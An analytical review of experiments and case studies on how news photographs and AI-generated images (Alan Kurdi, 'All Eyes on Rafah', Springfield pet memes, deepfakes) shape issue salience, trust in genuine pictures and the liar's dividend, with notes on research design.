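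Pictures could also make an issue matter more to people by stirring their emotions. In a survey after the attacks of September 11, 2001, both people's memories of the pictures and their feelings, especially sorrow and shock, predicted how concerned they were about terrorism. But people who already feared terrorism may have remembered the pictures better.

Powell and colleagues tested the separate and combined effects of news pictures and text. They chose the conflict in the Central African Republic because few Americans knew much about it. The 1,082 participants saw a news photograph, an article or both. The photograph showed either victims or armed militants, and the article stressed the obligation to intervene, stressed the risks, or was neutral. The experiment tested framing, which means emphasising one side of an issue. Framing can change opinions without making the issue seem more important.

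Among people who saw only a photograph, average support for military intervention on a 7-point scale was 4.43 for those shown the victims and 4.09 for those shown the militants. Among people who read only an article, it was 4.66 for the obligation version and 4.57 for the risk version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that images on their own frame an issue more strongly than text, but its figures are too imprecise to support that for opinions on intervention. Each text group had fewer than 60 people, about half as many as each photograph group. The margin of error on the difference between the text groups was about 0.4 points either way, so the articles could have had as large an effect as the photographs.

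News usually combines photographs and articles, so the result for the two together is more useful. Support for intervention then depended on the article, averaging 4.66 after the obligation article and 4.43 after the risk article, whichever photograph appeared beside it. Willingness to donate depended on the photograph, averaging 2.92 with the victims and 2.60 with the militants, whichever article people read. Both differences are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. The photograph's effect on a broader measure, which also covered discussing the conflict, signing a petition and protesting, could have been due to chance.

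If this division holds for generated pictures, a campaign that pairs a picture of a suffering child with a written argument should expect the picture to raise money and the argument to change minds. Participants rated reports with a photograph as more attention-grabbing than reports without one, but the experiment did not measure whether pictures or arguments made them consider the conflict more important compared with other problems.

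Some scholars use the term "second-level agenda setting" for influence over which features of an issue stand out, a concept close to framing. *A visual-verbal agenda* (Yaschur, 2014), a study of this kind, found that the tone of photographs and the tone of stories independently affected opinion. Negative photographs, like negative stories, produced negative opinions.

All these participants had to look at what the researchers gave them, but pictures seem to matter less when people choose their own news. Powell, van der Meer and Peralta, in *Picture power?*, found that headlines guided people's choice of stories far more than images did. If a picture doesn't draw readers into a story, it could change which issues they consider important only when they glance at it.

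### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy, drowned in the Mediterranean, and on September 2, 2015, photographs appeared of his body lying face down on a Turkish beach. According to *Rites de Passage* (2022), a study of refugees on Twitter, the image reached 20 million screens in less than 12 hours. The Syrian war had by then lasted more than four years and killed at least 250,000 people by a conservative estimate.

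Google searches for "Syria", "refugees" and "Aylan", a common spelling of the boy's name, rose sharply within days, then fell over the following weeks but stayed above their August level. The Swedish Red Cross had been raising money for Syrian refugees since August 4, so its records cover the weeks before and after the photograph.

| Period | Average given per day (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 |
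| First week after | 1,908,437 |
| Second week after | 404,626 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 |

The amount given each day rose 55-fold in a week. The number of donations rose more than a hundredfold, so the average gift shrank by over 40%, which suggests that the photograph drew in many people who gave a little. Giving then fell by almost four-fifths between the first week and the second, equivalent to halving about every three days. After that it halved roughly every ten days, and by the sixth week it was not reliably higher than before the photograph. The number of people seeking asylum in Sweden stayed high throughout, so the need had not declined in the same way.

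Some of the response lasted longer. In August, 106 people signed up to give every month, and in September 1,061 did. Hardly any of them had cancelled by January. (The published cancellation rate of 0.02% should probably be 2%, since 0.02% would be less than one person.) A short burst of attention can have lasting effects if it leads people to make a commitment while they still care.

The photograph almost certainly caused much of the first jump, because donations had been low for a month and the death toll had been rising for years. But on September 5, Germany and Austria began admitting thousands of refugees who had been stuck in Hungary, which would probably have raised searches and donations too. The photograph also came with a story about a named boy and his family, and no one can tell from the Red Cross records how much people would have given after reading that story without seeing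 the picture.

Searches and donations also differ from stated priorities, since a person can give 100 kronor for refugees and still consider schools the most important issue. The best evidence that the photograph affected the political agenda comes from Canada, where Kurdi had an aunt. According to *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability*, the photograph and the emotion it aroused made refugees a potent issue in the federal election that autumn, and eventually led to the resettlement of some 40,000 Syrians. The article cites a survey in which 83% of private refugee sponsors said that Kurdi's death had influenced them very much or somewhat. The survey covered only sponsors, so it can't show how many other people saw the photograph and did nothing.

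More attention did not always bring more sympathy. *Rites de Passage* describes a study of 961 tweets from Turkey and Belgium that found greater interest in refugees but no radical shift in how people discussed them. Another study found that after the first emotional response, the debate moved from an open-door policy towards stopping refugees from arriving. A picture that puts an issue on the agenda may therefore help opponents of the people who shared it.

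### "All Eyes on Rafah"

The most widely shared generated picture of 2024 shows rows of tents in a desert with snow-capped mountains behind them. White tents in the middle spell out "All eyes on Rafah". The picture contains no people and, unlike the photograph of Kurdi, does not record a real scene.

The slogan came before the image. In February 2024 Rik Peeperkorn of the World Health Organization told journalists that all eyes were on Rafah, the city in southern Gaza where hundreds of thousands of displaced people were sheltering and which Israel was threatening to invade. Protesters took up the phrase, and photographs in BBC's *All Eyes on Rafah* show them displaying it in Paris and Naples by early May. Israel's ground operation in the city began that month. On May 24 the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to halt the operation, which the World Affairs Council includes in its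 account of the background.

On May 26 an Israeli air strike and the fire that followed killed at least 45 people at a camp in Rafah, according to Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry. DW's *'All eyes on Rafah'* (2024) reports that the picture began to spread the next day, after Amirul Shah, a Malaysian student, posted it as an Instagram template that others could repost with a couple of taps. By May 30 Instagram had counted more than 47 million shares.

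An almost identical picture, with the same arrangement of letters and tents, had already circulated without going viral. Zila AbKa, a Malaysian teacher, told NPR that she had made it with Microsoft's image generator and posted it on February 14 to a Facebook group of about 250,000 people. She largely forgot about it until the viral version appeared, according to Michigan Public's *‘All eyes on Rafah’ is the Internet's most viral AI image* (2024). AbKa believes that Shah cropped out her watermarks and extended the background, which he denies.

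The February and May versions had much the same picture and slogan, so these can't explain why only the May version spread. Between the two dates, Israel invaded Rafah and bombed a camp there. The May version also had a template and support from celebrities such as the singer Dua Lipa. This rough comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows that posting the picture wasn't enough to make it spread.

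Felix Simon, who studies AI and public debate at Oxford, told NPR that AI mattered far less to the picture's spread than its simple slogan, symbolism, timing and celebrity involvement. He also noted that platforms are less likely to take down a picture without gore. They removed many graphic photographs of the strike, and Shah said Instagram had removed some of his posts of real war images. AI may have helped indirectly, by producing a picture about the war that moderators would leave up. An illustrator could have done the same without AI, and DW describes a widely shared drawing inspired by footage of an attack on a camp.

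Curiosity about the slogan certainly rose, as did shares. New Zealanders searched for the slogan more than 10,000 times in one day, according to RNZ's *What is 'All Eyes on Rafah' and why has it gone viral?* (2024). But people who search for a slogan may only want to know why their friends are posting it. Many news articles that week were about the picture itself, and reading about who had made it would have drawn more attention to AI than to Rafah. Generated advertisements later became a campaign issue themselves in Texas.

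No study seems to have measured whether people considered the war more important after seeing the picture. Those who shared it probably already cared about the war. An effect would be easier to find among their followers, such as people who followed Dua Lipa for her music and had ignored the war until she posted about it.

Two responses to the generated "All Eyes on Rafah" image offer a partial comparison of generated and genuine pictures, but not a fair test, because millions had already seen the original. Supporters of Israel circulated a generated image of a gunman standing over a baby, with the words "Where were your eyes on October 7?" People shared it about half a million times before Instagram removed it from some accounts, which Meta later called a mistake. Within days of the Rafah image's success, users were also spreading a genuine aerial photograph of a crowd around shrouded bodies.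 According to PetaPixel's *New 'All Eyes on Rafah' Image Goes Viral* (2024), the photograph's text urged people who had shared the AI image to share the real one.

### Cats, ducks and Springfield

In September 2024, supporters of Donald Trump shared generated pictures of him rescuing cats and ducks, after a false rumour spread that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. JD Vance, his running mate, claimed credit for setting the news agenda, saying that the American media had "totally ignored this stuff" until he and Trump started talking about cat memes.

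The order of events doesn't fit his claim very well. Scripps News' *How memes helped fuel an unfounded rumor about Haitians eating pets* notes in its timeline that *The New York Times* reported on Springfield's Haitian population on September 3, before the memes. The rumour reached X on September 5, in a screenshot of a Facebook post. The user who shared it began by reminding readers that the town had already been "all over National news". Counts of X posts about immigrants eating animals come from the research company PeakMetrics, as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *How a fringe online claim about immigrants eating pets made its way*.

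| Date | Events | Posts on X that day |
|---|---|---|
| September 6 | Popular conservative accounts spread the rumour with photographs and videos | 1,100 |
| September 7 | Memes begin to circulate | 9,100 |
| September 9 | Vance repeats the rumour, and House Judiciary Committee Republicans post a generated picture of Trump holding a duck and a cat | 47,000 |

Mentions of the rumour rose eightfold on the day the memes appeared, so the memes may have helped spread it. But real photographs and videos with false descriptions were also spreading then. One photograph showed a man carrying a goose in Columbus, a different city, in July. A police video showed the arrest of a woman accused of eating a cat in Canton, also in Ohio. She was born there and has no known connection to Haiti. Mentions peaked when a candidate for vice president repeated the rumour. PeakMetrics counted posts that mentioned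 eating animals, so it could also have missed a picture with a caption such as "Protect our ducks and kittens in Ohio!"

On September 10, a few hours before his debate with Kamala Harris, Trump posted two cat memes. In the debate he repeated the rumour to an audience of 67.1 million. He was answering a question about his opposition to a border bill, so immigration was already on the debate's agenda. Tim Murtaugh, one of his advisers, nevertheless told NBC that without the remark "we would otherwise probably not be talking about immigration". The remark changed which part of the issue people discussed and brought a lot of coverage to one town.

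National polls show no large rise in public concern about immigration. In the spring, 27% of Americans named it as the country's most important problem, and it had topped Gallup's list for three months running, according to a Gallup researcher interviewed in KRVS's *Is immigration a priority?* (2024). In October the figure was at least 18% but below 22%, according to Good Judgment Open's *In October 2024, what percentage of Americans will say "Immigration* (2024), a forecasting question settled by Gallup's result. Concern may have risen briefly in September, or the rumour may have kept it from falling further, but it did not return to its spring level. The episode did not replace the economy as a major concern either. A Gallup poll from September 16 to 28 found that 52% of voters considered the economy extremely important to their vote, the highest share since October 2008.

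The pictures may have mattered more to people who already believed the rumour. Tuquero (2024), in *Not-so-innocent 'cat memes'*, found that commenters rarely discussed whether the pictures were real. One person wrote that they didn't care if a video of armed cats was AI because it was "too cute", while others demanded prison for people who ate pets. The video's maker had posted it a month earlier as "Navy SEAL Kittens", with no mention of Ohio, and other users later gave it a political meaning.

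By September 16, state authorities had received at least 33 bomb threats in Springfield, and schools and public buildings had closed. Whitney Phillips, who studies digital platforms at the University of Oregon, told Tuquero that it is hard to tell whether the pictures themselves led to any threats. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said that a pen-and-ink drawing might have had the same emotional effect, and that AI's main contribution was scale. Memes can also reach a large scale without AI, since about 85% of the election memes that Chang and colleagues collected on Instagram earlier that year were not AI-generated.

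### Separating a picture from the news around it

Recent research on generated pictures has focused on engagement, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly measured how they affect the importance people give an issue. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* comes fairly close. During the Taiwanese protests it covers, generated symbols, such as a whale encircling the island, were among the easily shared images that helped people mobilise. Photographs of protest crowds spread widely but led to little discussion. The study did not measure whether seeing these images made people consider the protesters' cause more important.

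One way to find out is an interrupted time series, which uses regular surveys from before and after a picture appears:

importance on day t = a + b × t + c × after + d × days since the picture + error

"After" equals 0 before the picture appears and 1 from then on. In the equation, a is the starting level, b is the trend already under way, c is the immediate jump, and d is any change in that trend afterwards, for example because interest was fading. A comparison issue helps remove changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the share of people who name Gaza as an important problem jumps from 10% to 16%, while the share who name Ukraine rises from 12% to 14%. If both shares would have changed by the same amount without the new events, about 4 of the 6 points are specific to Gaza.

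Even then, those 4 points would combine the effect of the Rafah picture with that of the air strike the day before it spread. Using Ukraine as a comparison can't separate the two effects, because the strike affected interest in Gaza but not in Ukraine. Researchers could compare regions where the picture spread quickly with regions where it hardly appeared, since both had news of the strike. But the picture probably spread fastest where people already cared most about Gaza, so a difference between regions could reflect that existing interest.

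A randomised experiment would avoid that problem. Volunteers could install a browser extension that changes a few posts in their real feeds. They would all see the same news of the strike, and each would be randomly assigned to also see the generated picture, a genuine photograph, the slogan as plain text or no extra post. Comparing the generated picture with the plain text would show what the picture itself contributes, and comparing it with the genuine photograph would show whether it matters that the picture was generated.

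If 10% of the plain-text group named Gaza as an important problem, such an experiment would need nearly 1,800 people per group, or about 7,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. Researchers should ask the question without offering a list of issues, because a list that included Gaza would remind everyone of it. They should also ask more than once, because a single survey the next morning would miss a decline like the one in the Swedish donations.

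## Whether fakes make people doubt genuine pictures

Fabricated pictures may also make people doubt genuine ones, and this general distrust can arise without anyone encouraging it. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, cite the case as a sign that people can reject real footage even without a partisan motive.

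In strategic denial, someone with something to hide deliberately calls genuine evidence fake. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. Any support he kept through this denial would be a "liar's dividend", a term that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined.

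General distrust of pictures might make it easier for a politician to deny a genuine one, but either can occur without the other. A loyal supporter may accept the politician's denial while trusting photographs in general, and a suspicious viewer may doubt a picture that nobody has disputed.

### Uncertainty after a deepfake

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University tested whether a fake video causes general distrust in an experiment with 2,005 British adults. They used a BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama seems to call Donald Trump a "dipshit". Halfway through, a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele doing the voice while software matches Obama's face to his. One group watched the whole video. A second group saw only the first 26 seconds, and a third saw only a 4-second clip of the insult, so neither saw the reveal. Everyone then answered whether Obama had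 ever called Trump a "dipshit".

About 36% of those who saw the shortened versions answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal, in which Peele explains the trick. But the shortened versions did not make people more likely to answer "yes". About 16% of their viewers did, compared with 16.9% of those who saw the reveal. The usual summary is that the deepfake produced uncertainty more than deception.

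The 16.9% suggests the question measured deception poorly. Some people may have assumed that Obama had used the word in private, which would also explain some of the "I don't know" answers. Every group saw a deepfake, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered without one.

The researchers also concluded that uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media. People who answered "I don't know" did report slightly less trust, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale. But the researchers randomly assigned the videos, not the uncertainty, and people who gave that answer may be wary of social media for other reasons. The videos themselves made almost no difference to trust. The effects in the researchers' model add up to a fall of about 0.01 points among those who saw a shortened version, which is indistinguishable from zero.

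### Warnings that spread doubt

Ternovski and colleagues studied how hearing about deepfakes affects people, whether or not they see one. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched a fictional politician call for a law requiring doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw an actor's real performance and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not say that this video was fake.

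Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real video. Without a warning, participants could not tell the two versions apart, and the warning did not help them do so.

The second experiment used only genuine footage. In a 2002 debate Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for his party. The researchers showed the clip to 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican. Among those who saw the warning, 34.6% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. The warning also made people 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

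Printing a warning directly above a video may exaggerate the effect of ordinary news about deepfakes, because the warning looks like a comment on that video. Someone who reads an article about deepfakes and sees a clip of Romney three days later has less reason to connect them. The researchers acknowledge this gap in time but did not measure how quickly the effect fades.

Some extra doubt is also reasonable. A person who has learned that anyone can fabricate a speech should be a little less sure that a surprising speech is real. Whether the doubt does harm depends on how many genuine items people reject for each fake they catch.

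### Separating suspicion from discernment

Researchers can measure this with signal detection theory, which puts separate numbers on discernment and response bias. Let H be the share of fakes that people call fake, and F the share of genuine items that they call fake. Discernment (d') and response bias (c) are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If people answer "fake" equally often for fakes and genuine items, d' is 0. A positive c means they lean towards answering "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "fake".

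Suppose that a warning raises H from 70% to 80%. That looks like a success until one checks the genuine pictures.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake (H) | 70% | 80% |
| Genuine pictures called fake (F) | 20% | 31% |
| Discernment (d') | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.16 | −0.17 |

Discernment stays near 1.35, so people have become more suspicious without getting any better at telling fakes from genuine pictures. If half the pictures are fake, as in many experiments, overall accuracy stays at about 75%. In a feed where 50 of 1,000 pictures are fake, the same change means that people catch five more fakes (40 instead of 35) but wrongly reject about 105 more genuine pictures (295 instead of 190).

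Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, applied these measures to a warning about generative AI. In November 2023 they assigned 897 Canadians to watch a two-minute video or none. One video showed how to make a fake news story and picture of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another used the same tools to make a poem and picture about a car built from potatoes. Participants then judged whether the events in eight illustrated headlines had happened. Half the headlines were genuine, and the rest were false and made with AI.

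The Putin video raised the odds of a "fake" answer by 16%, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 54%. It did not improve discernment, which was 0.14 with the video and 0.12 without. Response bias moved towards "fake", from −0.07 to −0.22, but that change could be due to chance. These two results seem to conflict because the odds test treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which overstates certainty. The bias test used one score per person and is more reliable. The potato video had no reliable effect, so any harm probably comes from hearing about deception and not just from learning what the tools can do.

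### Doubt about authentic political pictures

A larger experiment, *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, measured suspicion of political pictures directly. Its 1,800 participants judged images drawn from a pool of 40 that had circulated on social media. Half were AI-generated and half were authentic, with equal numbers favouring Democrats and Republicans. Participants labelled 82% of the AI-generated images as AI, but also 36% of the authentic ones. Overall, they labelled 59% of the images as AI although only 50% were, a tendency the paper calls an AI attribution bias.

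Those shares give a discernment score (d') of about 1.27 and a lean towards answering "fake" (c) of about −0.27. Without that lean, people with the same discernment would have caught about 74% of the generated images and wrongly doubted about 26% of the authentic ones. The lean therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 36 percentage points of mistaken doubt, and the difficulty of the task accounts for the rest.

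Participants also often misjudged authentic images that conflicted with their politics, much as partisans had misjudged genuine clips in the experiment by Barari and colleagues. Knowing more about generative AI mainly helped people recognise generated images. Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, helped them judge both generated and authentic images. Teaching people only about the technology may therefore not improve their judgement of genuine photographs.

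The paper concludes that synthetic media is eroding confidence in authentic imagery. The experiment can't establish that, because it had no comparison group from a time or place without synthetic media. The task may also have created some of the suspicion, since people asked to sort pictures into real and fake expect to find some fakes. PsyPost describes a study in which participants saw only authentic photographs of faces, and most of them confidently called many of the faces fake.

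The British news experiment by Adena and colleagues gave people less reason to look for fakes. Participants read an article about protests in California and decided whether to sign up for the outlet's newsletter before the researchers asked them whether the picture was AI-generated. Of those who had seen the news agency's photograph without a credit, 47.2% said yes, compared with 45.8% of those who had seen the unlabelled AI version. Discernment was therefore about zero, and people leaned very slightly towards "real".

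Nearly half of the readers called the genuine photograph AI, but they had not necessarily doubted it as they read. Participants had to answer yes or no, and people who had paid no attention to the picture would split about evenly by guessing. Crediting the photographer reduced the share who called it AI only to 42.9%.

Mistaken doubt may still harm a newsroom. Readers who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. They also rated the outlet's quality lower. But the researchers did not randomly assign this belief, so readers who already distrusted the outlet could have been quicker to suspect its photograph.

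### How far the doubt spreads

Learning that the White House altered the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong gives a viewer good reason to check the next picture from the same account, but much less reason to doubt one from a news agency. Research on "spill-over" often concerns distrust that is limited to the sender.

*Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* (2026) reports two experiments in which 890 German speakers saw posts by fictional campaigning organisations, with real photographs or with labelled or unlabelled AI images. Labels made the AI images easier to recognise. They also reduced the credibility of the message and the organisation among people far from the political centre. This shows spill-over from a picture to its sender, but not that people went on to doubt other organisations' genuine photographs.

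Labelling some pictures can even make others seem more authentic. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) found that seeing labelled images slightly raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled ones, by about a fifth as much as labels lowered it for the images that carried them. A wrongly applied label threatens a genuine picture more directly. In *It Works When It Works*, AI labels made people think humans had played a smaller part in making political images, whether or not AI had made them, though the labels did not change how true the images seemed.

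General distrust therefore seems to depend on what prompts it. A frightening warning makes people doubt whatever they see next, while labels on particular pictures can make unlabeled ones seem more trustworthy. These experiments all measured reactions within a single session, so they can't show whether years of exposure to fakes reduce trust.

### Politicians who cry fake

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested strategic denial in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real scandals over insensitive or embarrassing remarks by four former politicians, two from each party. Participants read about a remark or watched a short video of it. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version of the claim cited how hard it has become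 to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

When people had only read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. If ratings follow a bell curve, either increase would move someone from the middle of the silence group to about its 57th or 58th percentile. In the first experiment, 44% of people said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician called the story fake.

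The claims raised support for the politician in both parties. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among those from the other party. Many in the other party only moved from strong to milder opposition, which may not change any votes.

The evidence is mixed on whether denial works by reducing belief in the scandal, as the researchers had expected. In three experiments, belief did not reliably change. But when the researchers asked more precisely in the last one whether the politician "really said" the words, denial lowered the share who believed it from 44% to about 35%. Some people may back a politician who fights the accusation even if they think it is true.

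Denials were much less effective against video, where only one of the researchers' four tests found a benefit. In that test, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then more people had heard of deepfakes, and the midterm elections had just taken place, so party feeling may have been stronger. The test also recruited people through a different company than the 2021 experiment, which had found no benefit. These differences make it difficult to identify the cause.

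A fact-check rejecting the politician's claim seemed to cancel the claim's benefit to the politician in the one experiment that included a fact-check. But that benefit was only 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check, so this is weak evidence that fact-checks would work against a more successful denial.

### A benefit against video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a large benefit, whereas Schiff and colleagues had mostly found none. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, recruited mainly through German-language social media, a genuine video of an American state politician slurring a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Democrat in Connecticut. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip online with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants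 then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

| Politician | Leadership rating after apology (1 to 7) | Leadership rating after deepfake claim (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Comey | 3.01 | 4.07 |

The average advantage was about 1.2 points, or roughly one standard deviation. That is several times the largest effect Schiff and colleagues found, and too large to be explained by chance even in a small sample.

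The studies probably disagree mainly because they used different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared denial of a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. An apology confirms the accusation, so the difference between denying and apologizing combines any benefit of lying with the damage done by admitting guilt. A politician who had said nothing might have scored close to the one who claimed the video was a deepfake.

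Grohmann's figures support this reading. The deepfake claim made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but the researchers attributed only 0.20 of the 1.22-point advantage to this, about a sixth. Even after the claim, viewers of Comey's video averaged 4.12 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided". Most of the advantage must have come from something else, most likely the damage done by the apology.

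The comparison can't be the whole explanation, though, because Schiff and colleagues also tested an apology after written scandals, and the false claim did only 0.10 standard deviations better. The type of scandal may explain why apologising did so much more harm to the politician in the German experiment. When a politician has made an offensive remark, an apology adds little to what the audience already knows. Slurred speech could be due to illness, exhaustion or alcohol, and an apology rules out the innocent explanations. Viewers judging slurred speech in a foreign language may also have been less sure of what they had heard, and therefore more willing to accept the politician's account.

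Grohmann and colleagues suggest familiarity as another reason. People in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and familiar material tends to seem truer. The German participants had rarely heard of the politicians. They had also lived through another year or more of news about deepfakes, which may have made the excuse more plausible. But they could not vote for either politician, and nearly two-thirds were students, so the result is weak evidence of how a candidate's own voters would respond.

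A better test would show everyone the same genuine video and randomly assign the response they see from the person in it, which could be silence, an apology, a plain denial or a claim that the video is a deepfake. Comparing the deepfake claim with silence would show whether lying works better than saying nothing. Comparing it with a plain denial would show whether the existence of deepfakes makes the lie more effective.

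### Whether the benefit depends on AI

Politicians denied true stories long before anyone could generate a video. Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with a flat denial that did not mention misinformation, again using written scandals. The appeal raised support by 0.06 standard deviations more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the experiment shows that lying about a true scandal can raise a politician's support, but not that fakes have made such lies more effective. The researchers note that even a flat denial may work better now than it once did, but their data can't test this.

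Researchers could test whether general distrust strengthens the liar's dividend by seeing whether a warning like the one Ternovski and colleagues used makes people more willing to accept a politician's denial of a genuine video. If the warning made no difference, the politician's supporters would probably have accepted any excuse.

There is little sign of the reverse effect, in which denials cause general distrust. In four experiments by Schiff and colleagues, people who read a politician's false claim that a story was misinformation trusted the media about as much as people whose politician stayed silent. Their trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower than that of people who read an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the press got the story right. Grohmann and colleagues found no reliable difference in media trust between people who read a denial and people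 who read an apology. Both teams tested a single denial, so their results may not hold when a politician in office repeats the charge every week.

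## Why the effect of a picture is hard to measure

Most experiments on synthetic imagery show each person one fake, once, and ask about it within minutes. Researchers have good reasons to work this way, including cost and ethics, but each choice limits what an experiment can establish. Some apparent disagreements about deepfakes, such as whether they do more damage than text, may come partly from these choices.

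### What to compare a picture with

A picture gives viewers many details at once. The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong showed her tears, age, clothes and surroundings, while the sentence "Levy Armstrong wept during her arrest" mentions only the tears. If people who saw the picture thought less of her than people who read the sentence, any of the extra details could explain the difference.

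Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a survey "information equivalent" if they leave people with the same beliefs about everything except the feature under study. Even versions that use only text often fail to do this. In one example, people decide whether to support an attack on a country that is developing nuclear weapons. Calling the country "a democracy" also changes where people think it is, so they may oppose the attack because they imagine a country in Europe rather than because it is a democracy. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the groups of people alike but doesn't stop the wording from changing their other beliefs. Only 14% of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of the problem.

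Researchers can check for the problem with a placebo test, a question about something the change to the picture should not affect. For the Levy Armstrong picture, they could ask participants whether they think she has a criminal record. If people who saw the tears answered differently from people who saw her neutral expression, they must have inferred more from the tears than that she was upset.

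Preventing the problem is harder. Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to think about a scenario in the abstract did not prevent it. Spelling out background details evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. For a picture, this would mean describing everything visible, and few people would choose to read a text like that.

How harmful a fake appears also depends on the comparison group. Suppose people who saw a fake picture rated a candidate 45 out of 100 on average. If people who saw nothing about the candidate gave an average rating of 55, the fake appears to have lowered the rating by 10 points. If the comparison group instead read the same false claim as text and gave an average rating of 47, the picture appears to have lowered it by only 2 points more than the text did.

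| What the comparison group sees | Their average rating | Damage from the fake | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 5 | The whole effect of the picture and its claim |
| The same claim as text | 46 | 1 | What the picture adds to the words |
| The genuine photograph | 53 | 8 | The effect of the alteration |
| An unrelated, neutral picture | 49 | 4 | The effect of this picture's content, beyond that of having any picture |

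A researcher could correctly report that the same fake did 1 point or 8 points of damage, depending on the comparison group. Including all four comparison groups would avoid this confusion, but the experiment would need two and a half times as many participants as one with two groups.

### Using AI to make matched pictures

To isolate the effect of one feature, researchers need two pictures that differ only in that feature. Image generators have made such pairs easy to make, so researchers can now study fakes with the same technology that produces them. But generators often change more than the researcher asked for.

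Pessin and Munger (2026), in *Beyond Text*, used generated pictures of rooms to study how people judge men and women for household mess. When they asked Google's Gemini 3 for two identical living rooms, one in a richer household and one in a poorer household, the poorer room came out much darker and had a different layout. Participants might then have reacted to the darkness rather than the poverty. The researchers added detail to their instructions whenever they noticed such a difference. They also had three language models rate the rooms for messiness, social status and signs of a child, and replaced pictures with unexpected ratings. This process catches only the differences that someone thinks to look for, and a language model may not notice what a person would.

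Editing a single picture usually works better than generating two. *A Methodological Framework for AI-Assisted Image Stimulus Design* reports that features other than the one being studied varied both in pictures generated from scratch and in pictures taken from databases. Editing only the studied feature in one base picture substantially reduced the problem. For *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), researchers had AI replace a marked area of each photograph and then restored the original pixels everywhere else. This guarantees an unchanged background but rules out changes to a whole scene, such as turning day into night.

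Editing one feature of a picture can change others too. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, planned a hypothetical experiment on whether a moustache makes a politician seem more trustworthy. They had official portraits of 819 male members of Congress, past and present, but only 31 wore moustaches, so they used a Gemini model to add and remove them. They then used another model to summarise each portrait as 1,024 numbers. From these numbers, they found that the editing had also changed other features of the portraits.

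The researchers address this by picking portraits more often if the versions with and without a moustache are otherwise alike. But when they prioritized close matches, the method largely set aside most of the portraits. The few that remained would give a cleaner estimate of a moustache's effect, but for a less typical set of politicians.

Researchers can also adjust for other features of a picture after collecting people's answers. Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, tried this on more than 9,000 protest photographs. People rate night-time protests as more violent, but night-time photographs also show more fire, smoke and police. The researchers had an image generator reproduce each photograph and used the numbers it computed in the process as a summary of the picture's content. Adjusting for that content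 cut the estimated effect of night by more than half, so much of the difference first attributed to darkness was due to other features, such as fire and police.

Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments*, extended the approach to features that appear partway through a video. They tested it on 10,000 levels of Super Mario Bros. played by software, because they knew the true effects there. Political researchers can't check the method in the same way, because nobody knows the true effects of a campaign video.

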